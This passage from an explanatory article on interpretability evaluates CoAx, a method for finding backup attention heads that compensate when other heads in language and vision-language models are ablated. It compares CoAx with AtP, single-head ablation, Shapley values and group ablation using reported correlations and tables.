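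The two rankings agreed better than chance in 11 of the 12 cases, but only slightly. The rank correlation averaged 0.12 overall, with averages of 0.20 for name movers, 0.19 for induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for heads that detect duplicate tokens. A single head's share of the repair may be too small to measure reliably, which would lower the correlation for any method. Even so, these results support only a weak general link between the CoAx score and repair.

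The other test used induction heads in eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers removed each model's four strongest induction heads and ten more chosen by the method being tested, then measured how much worse the model became at continuing a repeated sequence. They divided this decline by the decline when the ten heads were chosen at random. The last column below, calculated from their results for each model, leaves out Qwen2.5-7B.

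| Method | Average over six families | Without Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AtP* with GradDrop | 6.86 | 3.76 |
| CoAx | 6.70 | 3.55 |
| AtP | 6.59 | 3.43 |
| Ablating one head at a time | 4.20 | 4.41 |
| Next-strongest induction heads | 3.75 | 3.77 |
| Co-activation | 2.63 | 2.86 |

CoAx beat random selection on all eight models, but so did AtP* and ablating one head at a time. Its lead over single ablation comes entirely from Qwen2.5-7B, where CoAx scored 22.46 and single ablation 3.15. The test therefore shows that CoAx finds heads that matter in other models, but not that conditioning was necessary to find them.

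The earlier version of the paper suggests this is because induction heads share the work while all of them are active, so ordinary rankings can find the ones that compensate. That version also tested CoAx on groups of MLP neurons in the greater-than task. The groups it selected had only 1.5 times the effect of random ones, a difference within the noise. CoAx has its clearest advantage where the backups are nearly inactive until another component fails, but researchers have so far confirmed this with labelled heads only on IOI. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found self-repair in many later layers of several models, so there should be other circuits to test, but someone would first have to identify their backups by hand. No independent group appears to have replicated the CoAx results yet.

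### Choosing the primary set

CoAx requires the researcher to name the primary set of heads first, but self-repair can hide those heads too. On IOI, removing only one of the three name movers gave an AUC of 0.94, as good as removing all three. Removing all three along with one head from outside the circuit lowered the AUC to 0.92, and including four outside heads lowered it to 0.74. A researcher who is unsure of the primary set is therefore better off starting with a few heads they are confident about.

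Another option is to choose the starting set with a method that needs less compute. In the earlier version, Gong and colleagues removed the top three heads from AtP, EAP-IG or AtP* and used CoAx to choose four more. This roughly doubled the damage to the logit difference. For AtP, the damage rose from 1.28 to 3.11, compared with 1.69 when the four extra heads were random. However, the added heads were moderately important ones that compensated for whichever three had been removed, not the dormant backups found by removing the documented name movers first.

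Other methods ablate many components together, without first identifying a primary set. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied how information from an image reaches the text in models that process both. Ablating single heads made no significant difference on most samples, so the researchers scored heads by ablating 75% of them at once to reduce the influence of interactions. When they varied this share from 12.5% to 87.5%, the rankings from shares above 50% reached the same faithfulness and completeness with fewer heads.

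The example with p and b shows why ablating a large share of components can help. Suppose we ablate components at random and score each one by the average difference its own ablation makes, as in the Subsampling method that Kramár and colleagues tested. If we ablate 3% of components at a time, b scores 0.02, because p is nearly always present. If we ablate 75%, b scores 0.60 and p scores 0.80. However, every measurement then comes from a badly damaged model, where heads may behave in ways that have little to do with the original task.

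Shapley values, from game theory, are a compromise between the two. They average a component's effect over every order of removing the components, which gives 0.6 to p and 0.4 to b. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that estimates these values by sampling many combinations. This sampling takes far more runs than conditioning on one known set.

A large gap between group and single ablations doesn't always mean that backups exist. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models on images that conflict with what they have learned to expect. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed the answer on many examples, and on 85.5% of those no single head could change it. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. But ablating each head alone still reduced the margin between the answers, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so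 the pattern could arise from the heads' effects simply adding up. If the margin is 5 and each of 21 heads contributes 0.5, removing them all reverses the answer and removing any one does not, even though no head compensates for another. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare the loss in margin from ablating the whole group with the sum of the losses from ablating each head alone, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers and their backups.
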